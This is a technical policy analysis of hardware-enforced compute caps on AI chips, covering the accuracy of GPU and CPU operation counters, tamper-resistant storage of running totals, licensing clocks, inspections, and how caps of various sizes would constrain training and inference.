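This can be very slow. If a training job fills the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100, the tool has to save the contents to the host computer. That takes 1.25 seconds even at 64 gigabytes a second, the PCIe connection's maximum speed in one direction, while the 8,192 multiplication in FP16 takes about 1.1 milliseconds. Some measurements also require the tool to insert extra instructions into the kernel, which slows it further. A kernel that waits for a reply from the host computer usually hangs on the second run because the reply never comes.

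Most of this overhead comes from collecting many measurements at once. According to NVIDIA, the hardware counters add very little overhead, and the tool doesn't save or restore memory if one run is enough. A compute cap would need only the tensor counters, about one per format, and no record of which kernel did the work. Continuous exact counting therefore looks achievable if a manufacturer sets aside enough counters for it, though none of the continuous measurements in NVIDIA's documentation counts operations.

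The continuous measurements also have gaps. Monitoring software and profiling tools cannot use the same counters at once, so engineers have to pause monitoring while they profile. During the pause, the readings are blank for every GPU on the server. If engineers profiled a server for one day a month, the record would miss about 3% of its running time, even if no one was trying to hide anything. A cap would therefore need counters that other tools could not take over. Some GPUs also cannot collect all the continuous measurements at the same time, so the monitoring software switches between groups of counters and estimates each value from samples.

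### Errors that average out and errors that accumulate

A random error is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so it matters less as the total grows. Suppose each hourly reading is off by a typical 3%, with each error independent of the last. Five years contain about 43,800 hours, and the relative error in the total shrinks by the square root of that number:

3% ÷ √43,800 ≈ 0.014%

That is about six hours of work. The clock-sampling error is of this kind, and so are most of the fluctuations that disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues averaged the 6,144-GPU run by job.

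A biased counter is off by the same percentage, in the same direction, however long the chip runs. An H100 at 40% utilization in FP16 performs about 6.2 × 10^22 FLOP in five years. With a cap of that size, a counter that reads 3% too high stops the chip about 53 days early, and one that reads 3% too low gives the owner about 56 extra days. Across 100,000 chips, 3% of the five-year total is 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, or nearly 19 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

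A regulator could correct a constant bias by adjusting the limit. If padding always added 3%, for example, the cap could be 3% higher. But most biases depend on the workload. Padding adds 1.6% to the count for one matrix and 12% for another, and the format error varies from job to job. An adjustment for the average owner would be too loose for some and too strict for others. Still, errors of a few percent are small compared with the effect of the counting rule. Full recomputation adds 33% to the hardware count, and confusing FP8 with FP16 changes the total by a factor of two.

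### What happened with CPUs

Researchers have tested counters on ordinary processors (CPUs) for longer, though not very thoroughly. *Validation of hardware events for successful performance pattern identification* (2017) points out that there are many ways to read the counters but little research on whether the counts are accurate.

For *Non-Determinism and Overcount on Modern Hardware Performance Counter Implementations* (2013), Weaver, Terpstra and Moore wrote a test program of about 227 million instructions in assembly language, which let them work out the correct counts by hand. They ran it ten times on each of more than ten Intel and AMD processors. Few counters were correct on every run. Most counted an extra event whenever the hardware interrupted the program, for instance when a timer went off.

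Weaver and colleagues compared an Intel Core 2's count of total instructions with a software count for a set of standard benchmark programs. The hardware count was always too high, but mostly by less than 0.1% and never by more than about 0.6%.

Counts of particular kinds of arithmetic were far less consistent. For the same test program, the multiplication counter recorded about 600,000 events on one Intel processor and 70 million on one AMD processor. Some chips counted only integer multiplications, some included floating-point ones, and some counted a single instruction several times. Repeating the test would not have exposed these differences, because a counter can give the same total every time and still measure something different from its counterpart on another chip. One floating-point counter gave exactly 26,600,001 in every run on two AMD processors, while the nearest equivalents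 on Intel chips gave totals between about 39 million and 100 million. A cap that applied to several manufacturers' chips would need a single definition of what to count and a common test for all of them.

Intel's floating-point counters also became less accurate for a time. LIKWID's *intel sandybridge and counting flops* (2012) explains that an earlier design counted instructions when they retired, after the processor had finished them and committed the results. Intel's Nehalem and Westmere processors instead counted instructions when they executed. A processor often starts instructions before it is clear whether the program needs them, so the new counters included instructions that were later discarded.

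Overcounting was worse on the next generation, Sandy Bridge, whose counter also included repeated attempts to run an instruction that was still waiting for data. The developers of PAPI, a widely used library for reading counters, report that Intel engineers confirmed the overcounting and that its size depends on the algorithm. In *Preventing FP overcounts for AVX instructions on Sandy Bridge*, a post on Intel's forum, McCalpinJohn reported that the counts were nearly right when the data were in the processor's nearest cache and increasingly wrong as the data were farther away. Under a cap, the same arithmetic would use more of the chip owner's allowance if the program had to wait longer for its data.

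Later Intel processors count retired instructions again, and at least one counted exactly in tests. In *Applying the Roofline Model for Deep Learning performance optimizations*, Czaja, Grygielski and colleagues (2020) ran short assembly programs on an Intel Xeon Gold 6248. An addition raised the floating-point counter by one, and a fused multiply-add raised it by two. The counter also matched a hand count of the operations in a more complex program. Most of the team worked for Intel, and they tested only one model, but the method is simple enough for others to repeat.

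This history suggests that exact counting depends mostly on design priorities. Intel's counters were accurate when they recorded completed work but inaccurate when they recorded attempts. Manufacturers do not guarantee that performance counters are correct. *CounterPoint* (Lindsay, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that CPU counters are still hard to interpret because specifications are vague, designs are undisclosed, and sharing a few counters among many events adds noise. A compute cap would require the manufacturer to specify, test and guarantee the counter.

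### When the owner wants a low reading

All of the GPU counter results come from cooperative users. The researchers in Nvidia's study wanted their programs to run fast, and none of them stood to gain from low counter readings. An owner close to a cap would gain from them, and could get them without tampering with the meter by choosing workloads that it undercounts. An H100 that used only its general-purpose cores could perform up to 2.1 × 10^21 FLOP a year in FP32, and a tensor-core meter would record none of it. That is about a sixth of what the chip would do in FP16 at 40% utilization. The 99.8% figure for matrix multiplication describes how people write programs today, when they have good reason to use the tensor cores.

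One experiment tested workloads designed to mislead a measurement, but it estimated FLOP from outside signals rather than operation counters. A researcher trained small language models on two V100s, Nvidia data-center GPUs from 2017. Without seeing the code, the researcher tried to infer the number of operations from the GPUs' power draw, memory activity and traffic over the link between them. The researcher calibrated the method on two thirds of 88 workloads and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 200 random splits. The correct totals came from software that reads the dimensions of every matrix.

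A simple formula using all three signals had a median error of 15.1%. Using power alone reduced the error to 12.9%, and a small neural network reduced it to 10.4%. The researcher then altered the workloads to make the estimates too low. With unusually large batches or unusual settings for the attention layers, the median error rose to about 25%, and in the worst case the method missed 41% of the work. An owner who could sustain that undercount would get about 1.7 times the permitted computation. The neural network was the most accurate method on ordinary workloads but the easiest to evade. Limiting the GPUs' power did not help hide work.

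Inserting six-second pauses made the monitoring program count one training run as four. That error would affect a threshold on individual runs but not a cap on a chip's total compute, because the four parts still add up to the same total.

The experiment probably understates how much a determined owner could achieve. The same person designed the method and the attacks, ruled out tampering with the readings, and did not allow attacks that more than doubled the GPU time. All the training was in FP16, so the experiment did not test the method on formats that use different amounts of energy per operation. The power readings also came from sensors on the GPUs. A separate power meter would remove the need to trust those sensors, but the method would still require knowing how much energy each operation takes.

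## Whether the running total can be stored and protected for years

Even if a meter counts every operation correctly, a cap needs a total that survives years of restarts in the owner's hands.

### The size of the register

A chip keeps a count in a register, which has a fixed number of bits and returns to zero when it overflows. A 64-bit register can count to about 1.84 × 10^19. An H100 running at its FP16 peak would fill one in a few hours:

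1.84 × 10^19 ÷ 989 trillion ≈ 18,600 seconds, or about 5.2 hours

Each extra bit doubles that time:

| What an H100 counts, at its peak rate | 64 bits | 80 bits | 96 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP in FP16 | 5.2 hours | 39 years | 2.5 million years |
| FLOP in FP8 | 2.6 hours | 19 years | 1.3 million years |
| FLOP weighted by bits | 19 minutes | 2.4 years | 160,000 years |
| Clock cycles | 295 years | 19 million years | over a trillion years |

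A 96-bit register would not overflow within the life of any chip. A manufacturer could also keep the register at 64 bits and count in units of a million operations, in which case it would take nearly 600 years to fill at the chip's FP16 rate. Either change would need a negligible share of the transistors on a chip that has 80 billion, so the size of the register is not a serious obstacle.

### Surviving a power cut

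An ordinary register loses its contents when the power goes off. O'Gara and colleagues, in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, propose keeping the total in a monotonic counter, which can only increase and keeps its value without power. They expect it to use flash memory, the kind in USB sticks. But flash is too slow to update after every operation, and frequent rewriting wears it out, so they suggest saving the total about once an hour.

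Saving the running total every hour would take about 43,800 writes in five years. If one flash location survived 10,000 rewrites, it would wear out in about 14 months, but the chip could rotate the saves among five locations to last the full five years.

If the chip saves its total once an hour, a power cut erases the record of any work since the last save, and an owner could cut the power on purpose. O'Gara and colleagues propose adding a capacitor that holds enough energy to save the final value as the power fails. Without a capacitor, the chip could round its total up at every start to cover any work the last save missed. This would keep work from going uncounted, but it would also count work the chip never did against the owner.

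A chip that charges for each block of running time in advance makes the same trade. Meta's 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 give a sense of the cost. Suppose they came at random times and each one cut the power to every chip:

| Block charged in advance | Saves in five years | Extra allowance used |
|---|---|---|
| One minute | 2.6 million | 0.3% |
| One hour | 43,800 | 19% |
| One day | 1,826 | about 760% |

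The actual waste would be lower, since a training job can often restart without powering down every chip. Still, the table shows why the memory's endurance matters, because the small blocks that limit how much owners lose to ordinary faults also wear out flash quickly.

A capacitor could remove most of this waste. The chip would count an hour of use in advance and, if the power failed, use the capacitor's stored energy to record the unused part as a credit against the total. If the capacitor stopped working, the record would still include all past use, but the owner would lose some allowance and so would have a reason to maintain the capacitor.

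### Fuses, counters and signed records

Nobody should be able to replace a saved total with an older, lower one. Petrie warns that outsiders can usually rewrite standard flash memory easily. If the chip signed each saved total, it could reject a forgery, but an old total would still have a valid signature. The chip therefore needs its own record that cannot be returned to an earlier state.

The simplest permanent record is a set of fuses, which are microscopic links that a chip can burn but never restore. Fuses can record, for example, the oldest firmware version that the chip will accept. They cannot hold an ordinary binary total, because counting from 1 to 2 changes 01 to 10, which would require restoring a burned fuse. The chip instead burns one fuse for each step, so 100 fuses can count only to 100.

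Petrie guesses that an existing chip might have tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If it has 100 and they must last five years, the budget is:

1,826 days ÷ 100 ≈ 18 days per mark

The license in Petrie's example lasts 5.8 days at full clock speed, so a chip in constant use would need about 312 marks. He suggests issuing larger allowances less often. But his design discards the unused balance when the power goes off, so a power cut at a random point in an 18-day license would waste nine days on average. Burning the fuse at the end of the 18 days would avoid the waste, but a chip that lost power on day 17 would record none of its use under that license. Ordinary flash memory could not safely store the progress between marks, because an owner who could restore an old copy could do so before each mark was due and prevent it from ever being made.

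A new chip could include more one-way memory. For some of his embedded security blocks, Petrie proposes antifuses, links that start open and that the chip can close permanently. He calculates that 2,000 antifuses per block would cover daily licenses for five years. If all 10,000 blocks on a chip used them, the chip would need 20 million. Closing an antifuse takes a high voltage from outside the block, and Petrie notes that this supply may be vulnerable. A block should therefore confirm that the antifuse has closed before it grants the allowance.

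Signed external storage works if the chip also has a small monotonic counter. The chip gives each saved record a serial number, keeps the latest number in the protected counter, and rejects any record whose number doesn't match. This would be useful for a large record, such as a separate total for each number format. It saves little for a single 96-bit total, because the chip has to update the protected counter at every save anyway.

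A chip can also work without storing a total, as in the main version of Petrie's embedded off-switch, where every restart requires new licenses. The regulator would then track the running total by adding up the allowances it had issued. That total is an upper limit on the chip's use, since it includes any allowance lost when the power went off. With Meta's 16,000 chips and 466 interruptions, again assuming that each interruption cut power to every chip, the owner would need about 7.5 million renewals in 54 days, counting one per chip per interruption.

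The protected flash counter with a capacitor looks like the best of these options for storing a running total of operations, because it can record small amounts of work without constant contact. O'Gara and colleagues consider fuses practical only for rare events, such as activating a license. However, the flash counter needs new hardware, while chips already in use may have a few spare fuses.

### Telling when a month has ended

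Unlike a lifetime cap, a per-period cap needs a clock. Counting the chip's own clock cycles is not enough to tell when a new period begins, because the cycles stop when the chip is off.

Dates in the licenses solve part of the problem. The regulator tracks the date and issues one license a month, and the chip treats the latest license date it has received as the earliest possible current date. Once it has accepted the June license, it can refuse the one for May. But a chip that has received only the January license cannot determine whether the current month is January or December.

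An owner could therefore save up licenses and use them in quick succession. Suppose each monthly license allows 10^20 FLOP, which an H100 at 40% utilization performs in about three days. Twelve saved licenses would let the chip do a year's permitted work in 35 days. The total for the year would still be correct, but a limit meant to keep training slow would fail.

A real-time clock, which tracks calendar time, would let the chip reject expired licenses. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a monotonic counter that ticks at a steady rate and corrects itself for changes in temperature and pressure. A battery would keep it running while the chip was off. The clock would not have to be very precise, because an error of two seconds a day adds up to about an hour in five years, which hardly matters for a monthly allowance.

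The harder requirement is preventing the owner from changing the clock's speed or setting. If the clock's sensors detect something abnormal, the chip could delete the keys it needs for licensing. A dead battery needs a milder response, because honest owners' batteries will die too. The chip could stop relying on its clock and wait for a newly dated license, which would restore the correct date without granting an extra allowance.

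Al Ramiah and colleagues describe licenses that limit use and licenses that limit time. A per-period cap combines the two. Regulators who can accept some stockpiling could omit the clock and keep only the usage limit.

### What the hardware must guarantee

Security features on present accelerators mostly protect the owner's data from other people. A compute cap has to protect a number from the owner, who has the chip in hand for years. That leads to several requirements:

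- The chip must run only authentic, up-to-date firmware, because firmware may read the meter and update the total. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 describes a security device that checks the firmware before the GPU starts and blocks old versions. Petrie infers that the H100 has the secure memory a license system needs, though it is unclear how much of it is free.
- Only the meter should be able to change the total, and the total must stay with its chip. O'Gara and colleagues suggest connecting the protected memory to a single component. They also describe component pairing, in which parts check one another's identity and refuse to work in a new combination.
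- Several meters should agree. An operation count, a cycle count and an energy reading are most useful together if they come from separate circuits, so that one fault cannot lower all three.
- Interference with the hardware must leave a trace or trigger a response, such as erasing the chip's keys.
- The halt must act on circuits the chip cannot work without. The check that triggers it should be part of an operation that every program performs often.
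- A missing or unreadable total must count as a full one. Otherwise, damaging the memory would give the owner a fresh allowance.

Some of these protections would also penalize honest owners. One is Petrie's rule that a chip discards its remaining allowance when its meters disagree. Suppose each chip compares its meters once an hour and one comparison in a million gives a false alarm. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, two or three would lose their allowance every day. The meters also disagree when nobody has tampered with them, since the energy used per operation varies with the number format and the amount of data moved. The permitted range must be wide enough to allow for this variation, so some false readings could fall within it and go undetected.

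The enclosure is difficult to build. Much of the research on protecting hardware from its holder concerns small devices such as smart cards, but Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, according to Petrie and Aarne. An enclosure has to let that heat out without letting tools in. It also has to work when the power is off, which usually requires a battery for its sensors. Alternatively, the chip's secret key can be derived from the enclosure's electrical properties, so that damaging the enclosure destroys the key. This needs no battery, but generating the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks unless the enclosure also has active sensors.

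Anyone who could remotely trigger a destructive response to tampering could disable a data center. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* therefore proposes a tamper-response system that is separate from the guarantee processor and cannot be triggered from outside.

### Three designs and three kinds of owner

Ansari argues that "tamper-proof" means little until one specifies who is doing the tampering. He distinguishes commercial companies, well-funded groups without state backing, and states. He does not grade every pairing of these owners with his three designs for the meter, but his analysis suggests roughly this:

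| Design | Commercial company | Well-funded private group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing counters | Adequate if the owner cooperates and firmware checks are strict | Weak, because firmware can reach the counters | Weak |
| Distributed blocks | Strong | Uncertain, because small blocks may lack room for defenses | Costly to defeat chip by chip, but exposed to a flaw planted during manufacture |
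| Guarantee processor | Strong | Better, because one enclosure can hold stronger defenses | Exposed to the same planted flaw, and to specialized laboratories |

A company that wants to avoid license fees would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and license checks. Techniques that many chips already use can address those, at least in principle. A well-funded private group could also attack the hardware, though only selectively. For hardware attacks, Ansari doubts Petrie's figure of 40,000 transistors per security block. He thinks it leaves too little room for the extra circuits that smart cards and payment terminals need to avoid leaking information and to detect interference.

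That objection doesn't rule out distributed blocks, but they might need more chip area. If each block needed three times as many transistors, ten thousand blocks would take up 1.5% of an H100 instead of 0.5%. Larger blocks would also be harder to fit beside the circuits they control, and engineers could use fewer of them. The objection is more serious for blocks that store secret keys than for Petrie's main design, which stores none.

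States have laboratories that can examine and alter individual chips. Ansari considers it impractical to do this to thousands of chips and worries more about a hidden flaw that a state plants during design or manufacture, since it would affect every chip in a production run. No enclosure protects against such a flaw, so buyers and regulators would have to compare randomly chosen chips with the approved design.

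Existing enclosures have an encouraging but limited record. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they find it hard to estimate how much defeating each additional device would cost. That cost matters most for a cap, because a developer needs thousands of working chips and gains little from unlocking one.

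### Seals and inspections

Tamper-evident hardware is easier to build than an enclosure that disables the chip, and CNAS (2024) says it may be enough where inspectors can occasionally examine the hardware. Ansari compares this approach to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which uses seals, cameras and visits to detect the diversion of nuclear material.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If an owner had altered 1% of 100,000 chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one altered chip about 95% of the time. If the owner had altered only 0.1%, or 100 chips, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. But 100 altered chips could do little harm by themselves. At 40% utilization in FP16, 100 H100s perform about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP a year, roughly an eighth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

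This calculation assumes that the seals work and that inspectors choose the sample. Petrie and Aarne mention reports that some Cold War seals could be defeated, but think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large share of a data center's chips without being noticed. Cameras, which most data centers already have, would make it harder still.

Inspections work poorly against an owner who doesn't mind being caught. If inspectors came every three months and an owner unlocked all 100,000 chips the day after a visit, the chips could perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP before the next one. The inspectors would discover the violation only after the training run was over. Inspections also work poorly for smuggled chips, because inspectors don't know where to find them.

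For this reason, Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence enough for verifying past use, but for promises about future use they want hardware that disables itself when tampered with. A compute cap is such a promise. A government could still rely on seals for a cap on domestic companies, which have licenses and reputations to lose. Between rivals, seals would at best reveal that one side had broken the agreement, which would help only if it happened early enough to act on. More frequent visits would help, as would a regular signal from each enclosure that it was intact.

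### What the counters could reveal

Detailed readings can show what a chip has been doing. Ansari cites classifiers that used power, network traffic, processor utilization and memory traffic to recognize AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The share of multiply-accumulates among all instructions is another clue. A competitor or foreign government with such readings might learn when a developer started a large run or changed its methods.

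The amount of detail in the readings matters more than whether the chip has a meter. A lifetime total is a single number that doesn't show when the chip did the work or what kind of work it was. Hourly readings from six meters would produce about 263,000 numbers in five years. Using several meters to detect tampering conflicts with limiting this detail only if the readings leave the chip, and they don't have to, because the chip can compare its meters internally.

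Nvidia's confidential-computing mode protects a program and its data from the machine's operator. To enforce a cap, the meter would have to keep counting in this mode while hiding the detailed counts from everyone else. It is an open question whether Nvidia's performance counters can do this. If the mode switched them off, an owner could run confidential jobs without adding to the total, so the meter would need its own counter. Petrie and Aarne note that, as of April 2025, Nvidia did not claim that the mode could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

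A local cap avoids most of the disclosure, because the chip checks the total itself and nobody outside needs to read it. If a regulator wants evidence, the chip can sign a statement that its total is below a stated threshold without giving the figure. The thresholds should be fixed in advance, because a regulator who could choose them freely could halve the range of possible totals with each question. Ten questions would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size.

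Keeping the total secret makes a faulty meter harder to notice. Inspectors could test the meter by running a matrix multiplication of known size and reading only the increase in the chip's total. For two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices, the increase should be about 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP, plus any padding, whatever the owner had run before. This would reveal a broken meter, but not one that undercounted only other workloads.

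## What a cap of a given size would limit

Even if every chip had an accurate, tamper-proof counter, a regulator would still have to choose the operation count at which a chip stops. At 40% utilization in FP16, an H100 performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP a year. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 800 chip-years, or 9,600 chips running for a month. Reaching 10^26 FLOP takes about 8,000 chip-years.

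No single chip comes near either figure. In five years an H100 performs about 6.2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of 10^25, so a cap of 10^25 on each chip would never take effect. To keep a whole fleet below a threshold, the regulator has to divide the threshold by the number of chips. For 10^26 FLOP, that gives:

| H100s in the fleet | Cap on each chip | Work at 40% utilization before it stops |
|---|---|---|
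| 1,000 | 10^23 FLOP | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10^22 FLOP | 292 days |
| 100,000 | 10^21 FLOP | 29 days |
| 1,000,000 | 10^20 FLOP | 2.9 days |

For a large fleet, the cap on each chip would have to be very small. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU accelerators in the third quarter of 2026 alone, equivalent to 2 million H100s. To keep those chips below a combined 10^26 FLOP, each would have to stop after about 35 hours.

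### One total for all kinds of work

Chips that reached the cap would stop, whether they were training a model or answering users' questions. Suppose the owner of 100,000 H100s uses 20,000 to train a model and 80,000 to answer questions. The training chips could perform 5 × 10^21 FLOP each before the model passed 10^26. But the regulator could not safely cap the training chips at that higher number and leave the others uncapped, because the owner could move any chip from one job to the other. Petrie and Aarne describe a developer who claims to use 80% of a data center to answer questions while using all of it for one training run.

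If every chip had the same cap of 10^21 FLOP, the 20,000 training chips could perform at most 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train the model. The chips answering questions would also stop when they reached the cap, but they would take longer to reach it at lower utilization. At 10%, they would run for about 117 days.

A per-chip cap therefore limits an owner's total computing, and only indirectly the size of any one model. This owner could use the fleet's 10^26 FLOP to train one large model, to train ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, or entirely to serve users. If a looser cap let each H100 run for five years at 40% utilization, the fleet could perform 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for 62 training runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

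Proponents acknowledge that a developer could split a training run into pieces that each stay under the cap. To prevent this, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest adding limits on cluster size or a central license server. Ansari cites a RAND model in which someone disguises the training of BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP. One H100 could complete one of those jobs in about ten months. Under a per-chip cap, a developer would have little need to disguise a run, because large training runs already use thousands of chips. Limiting the compute used to train one model requires a way to link the counts from all the chips that contributed to it, such as the FLOP log proposed for guarantee processors.

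### A lifetime cap raises the price of computing

A lifetime cap shortens a chip's service life. With a cap of 10^22 FLOP, an H100 would stop after 292 days at 40% utilization, or about 19 months at 20%. The owner could then replace it, but would need five capped chips in total to do the work of one uncapped H100 running at 40% for four years.

Where new chips are freely available, a lifetime cap acts like a tax on computing. It multiplies hardware costs but not electricity costs, and the richest developers can best afford it. The cap firmly limits total computing only for owners who cannot replace their chips.

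A cap high enough to avoid this cost would do little to restrict the most advanced training. Petrie and Aarne cite an Epoch AI analysis suggesting that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next generation launches. An H100 bought on the day its successor launched would perform 3.4 to 4.9 × 10^22 FLOP in that time at 40% utilization. A cap above that range would mostly affect people who bought the chip second-hand or kept it for less demanding work.

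### A per-period cap limits the average speed

A cap of 10^21 FLOP per quarter on each H100 would limit the chip to an average of about 127 trillion FLOP/s over 91 days. That is 13% of its FP16 peak and about a third of the speed it would average uncapped at 40% utilization. An owner with three times as many chips would recover nearly all of the lost computing.

The chip could still run at full speed for 29 days, use up its quarterly allowance, and wait for the next one. An owner could also start 29 days before the end of a quarter and continue for 29 days into the next. In those 58 days, 100,000 chips would perform 2 × 10^26 FLOP without a pause, twice what the regulator may have intended. A rolling limit on the last 90 days would prevent this, but each chip would have to store 90 daily totals instead of a single total.

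Neither version limits how large a model can eventually become, because a developer can save the model and resume training when the next allowance arrives. The fleet could put 4 × 10^26 FLOP into one model in a year. To stretch a run of 10^26 FLOP over a full year, the regulator would have to limit each chip to 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP per quarter, or about a week of computing. The delay might be useful if it gave inspectors time to test the model between stages.

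### A per-license cap depends on the issuer

With licenses, the size of the allowance matters less than whether the issuer renews it. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let the issuer refuse renewal if the chip had moved to a prohibited country or had a link to a banned user, or if new export controls applied. Petrie and Aarne suggest making renewal depend on audited evidence that the owner had followed the rules.

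A license could therefore limit the size of a single model, which a lifetime or per-period cap cannot do on its own. The limit would come from the audit, though, and the count would mainly determine how often the owner was audited.

If an owner's 100,000 chips have each just received a license for 10^21 FLOP, the owner can still perform 10^26 FLOP after the issuer refuses to grant more licenses. To reduce that total to 10^25, the issuer would have to grant 10^20 FLOP per license, and the fleet would need about 12.5 million licenses a year at 40% utilization.

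### Exported chips, rented chips and small owners

A lifetime cap works best on exported chips whose number is known and whose buyers have no other supplier. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed many countries about 50,000 high-end GPUs each. If these were H100s with a cap of 10^22 FLOP each, a country's chips could never perform more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP in total. Smuggled chips would have the same cap but would add to the total, and 25,000 of them would raise it by half. To hold the original 50,000 to 10^26 FLOP, the cap would have to be 2 × 10^21 FLOP per chip, which a chip would reach in 58 days at 40% utilization, and few customers would buy one on those terms.

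Caps are a poor way to control rented chips, because the operation count stays with the chip when the customer leaves. A cloud company with a million H100s, each limited to 10^21 FLOP per quarter, could sell one customer 10^26 FLOP by providing 100,000 of them for 29 days. The customer would pay about $126 million at $1.80 an hour per H100, a price that *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls rather optimistic. The next customer could not use those chips until the new quarter.

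The cloud provider's own records are more useful here. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code. A customer could avoid the warnings by dividing the work among several providers, so the providers would have to share their records.

A uniform cap would burden small owners without preventing much. A laboratory with eight H100s would need about 100 years to perform 10^25 FLOP, but a cap of 10^21 FLOP would stop each chip after 29 days. A regulator could give small owners a higher cap, but they might pool their chips. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. These are far smaller than the leading models, so pooling is currently a less effective way to get around a cap than buying or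 renting more chips.

### How the counting rule changes what owners do

Without a cap, developers mostly try to save time and money. A cap gives them a reason to save whatever the meter counts.

If the meter counts every operation equally, an H100 at 40% utilization uses up an allowance of 10^21 FLOP in 29 days in FP16 and in half that time in FP8. The number of operations is the same either way, so a smaller format speeds up training but no longer allows more of it. An owner who is short of allowance but has plenty of time would choose the format that achieves the most per operation, which will often be a larger one. For example, the less precise of the two 4-bit formats that Nvidia compared would use 36% more of the allowance to reach the same result.

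Weighting operations by bits would allow more operations in lower-precision formats. An allowance of 1.6 × 10^22 would permit 10^21 operations in BF16, 2 × 10^21 in FP8 or 4 × 10^21 in FP4. In practice, the gain from FP4 would be smaller. A run that mixed formats as Nvidia's FP4 run did, averaging about 5.9 bits per operation, could contain about 2.7 times as many operations as one entirely in BF16. Owners of newer chips with fast FP4 circuits would gain the most.

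This adds to the case for a plain count. A bit-weighted cap would reward developers for adopting formats they already want for speed, and would let them train for longer as the formats improved.

Other counting rules would also influence purchases and designs. If recomputation counted, owners would buy more memory to avoid it. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) gives an example from Executive Order 14110, which set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological data and 10^26 for other models. A developer could keep biological data just under half of the total and qualify for the higher threshold, even if the model was still good at biology.

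### A fixed cap and falling compute needs

Developers need less computation each year to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI estimated that the requirement halves about every eight months, or falls by a little under threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this alongside two similar figures, about threefold from a study of prices and a guess of fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

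Newer estimates vary far more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the annual fall at several-fold, and possibly tenfold or more, but notes that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by close to a factor of ten. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* fitted a trend for each level of ability, using the models that reached that level with the least training compute, and combined the trends using subjective weights.

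The table applies three of these rates to a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today:

| Annual fall in compute needed | After one year | After three years | H100 time needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | about 300 chip-years |
| 10 times | 10^25 | 10^23 | 8 chip-years |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^20 | about two weeks on one chip |

The last row is hard to believe because it would mean that, after three years, one H100 could match a present 10^26 FLOP run in two weeks. A sixtyfold fall may describe how quickly developers caught up with particular models, but it probably cannot continue for three years. Even the slowest rate is a serious problem for a fixed cap. Three years from now, a fleet limited to 10^26 FLOP could train a model that would take 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP today. Over a chip's five-year life, a lifetime cap set at the factory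 would become about 240 times looser by this measure.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which supports compute governance, says that progress in hardware and software will erode many of its mechanisms over time. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use broad tests of models' abilities to decide when to lower a threshold. If a new model matched an older one with a third of the computation, for example, the threshold could fall accordingly. Lowering the threshold would work with renewable licenses, but each reduction would leave owners less computing for other work.

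A cap might itself slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gain from better methods depends heavily on the scale of training. It suggests that at 10^16 FLOP the gain over about a decade could be only about 20-fold, compared with an earlier study's estimate of 22,000-fold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that the apparent progress would have been much smaller if developers had not kept increasing their compute. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article for Epoch AI by a University of Chicago team, reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

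This is a reason to prefer a cap on chips to a threshold on models. According to a headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending. An on-chip counter would count the operations used in experiments that lead to better methods, whereas a threshold on finished models may leave out most of those experiments.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain. A fleet allowed 10^26 FLOP would still have ten billion times as much compute as the 10^16 FLOP at which the measured gains were small. Epoch AI suggests that most of the improvement may come from better training data, which a developer can sometimes obtain without much compute. Capped developers could also adopt methods that uncapped developers had discovered.

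### Computation after training

Legal thresholds mostly cover the computation used to make a model and leave out the computation used to run it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that this leaves a large gap, because a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 if it reasoned for longer or tried each problem many times. The paper does not report an experiment that shows this.

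*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) makes a similar argument but notes that a GPT-4-level model might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times its usual computation, because the benefit levels off until researchers find better ways to use it. It adds that a threshold covering this kind of use would depend on what people did with the model as well as on the model itself.

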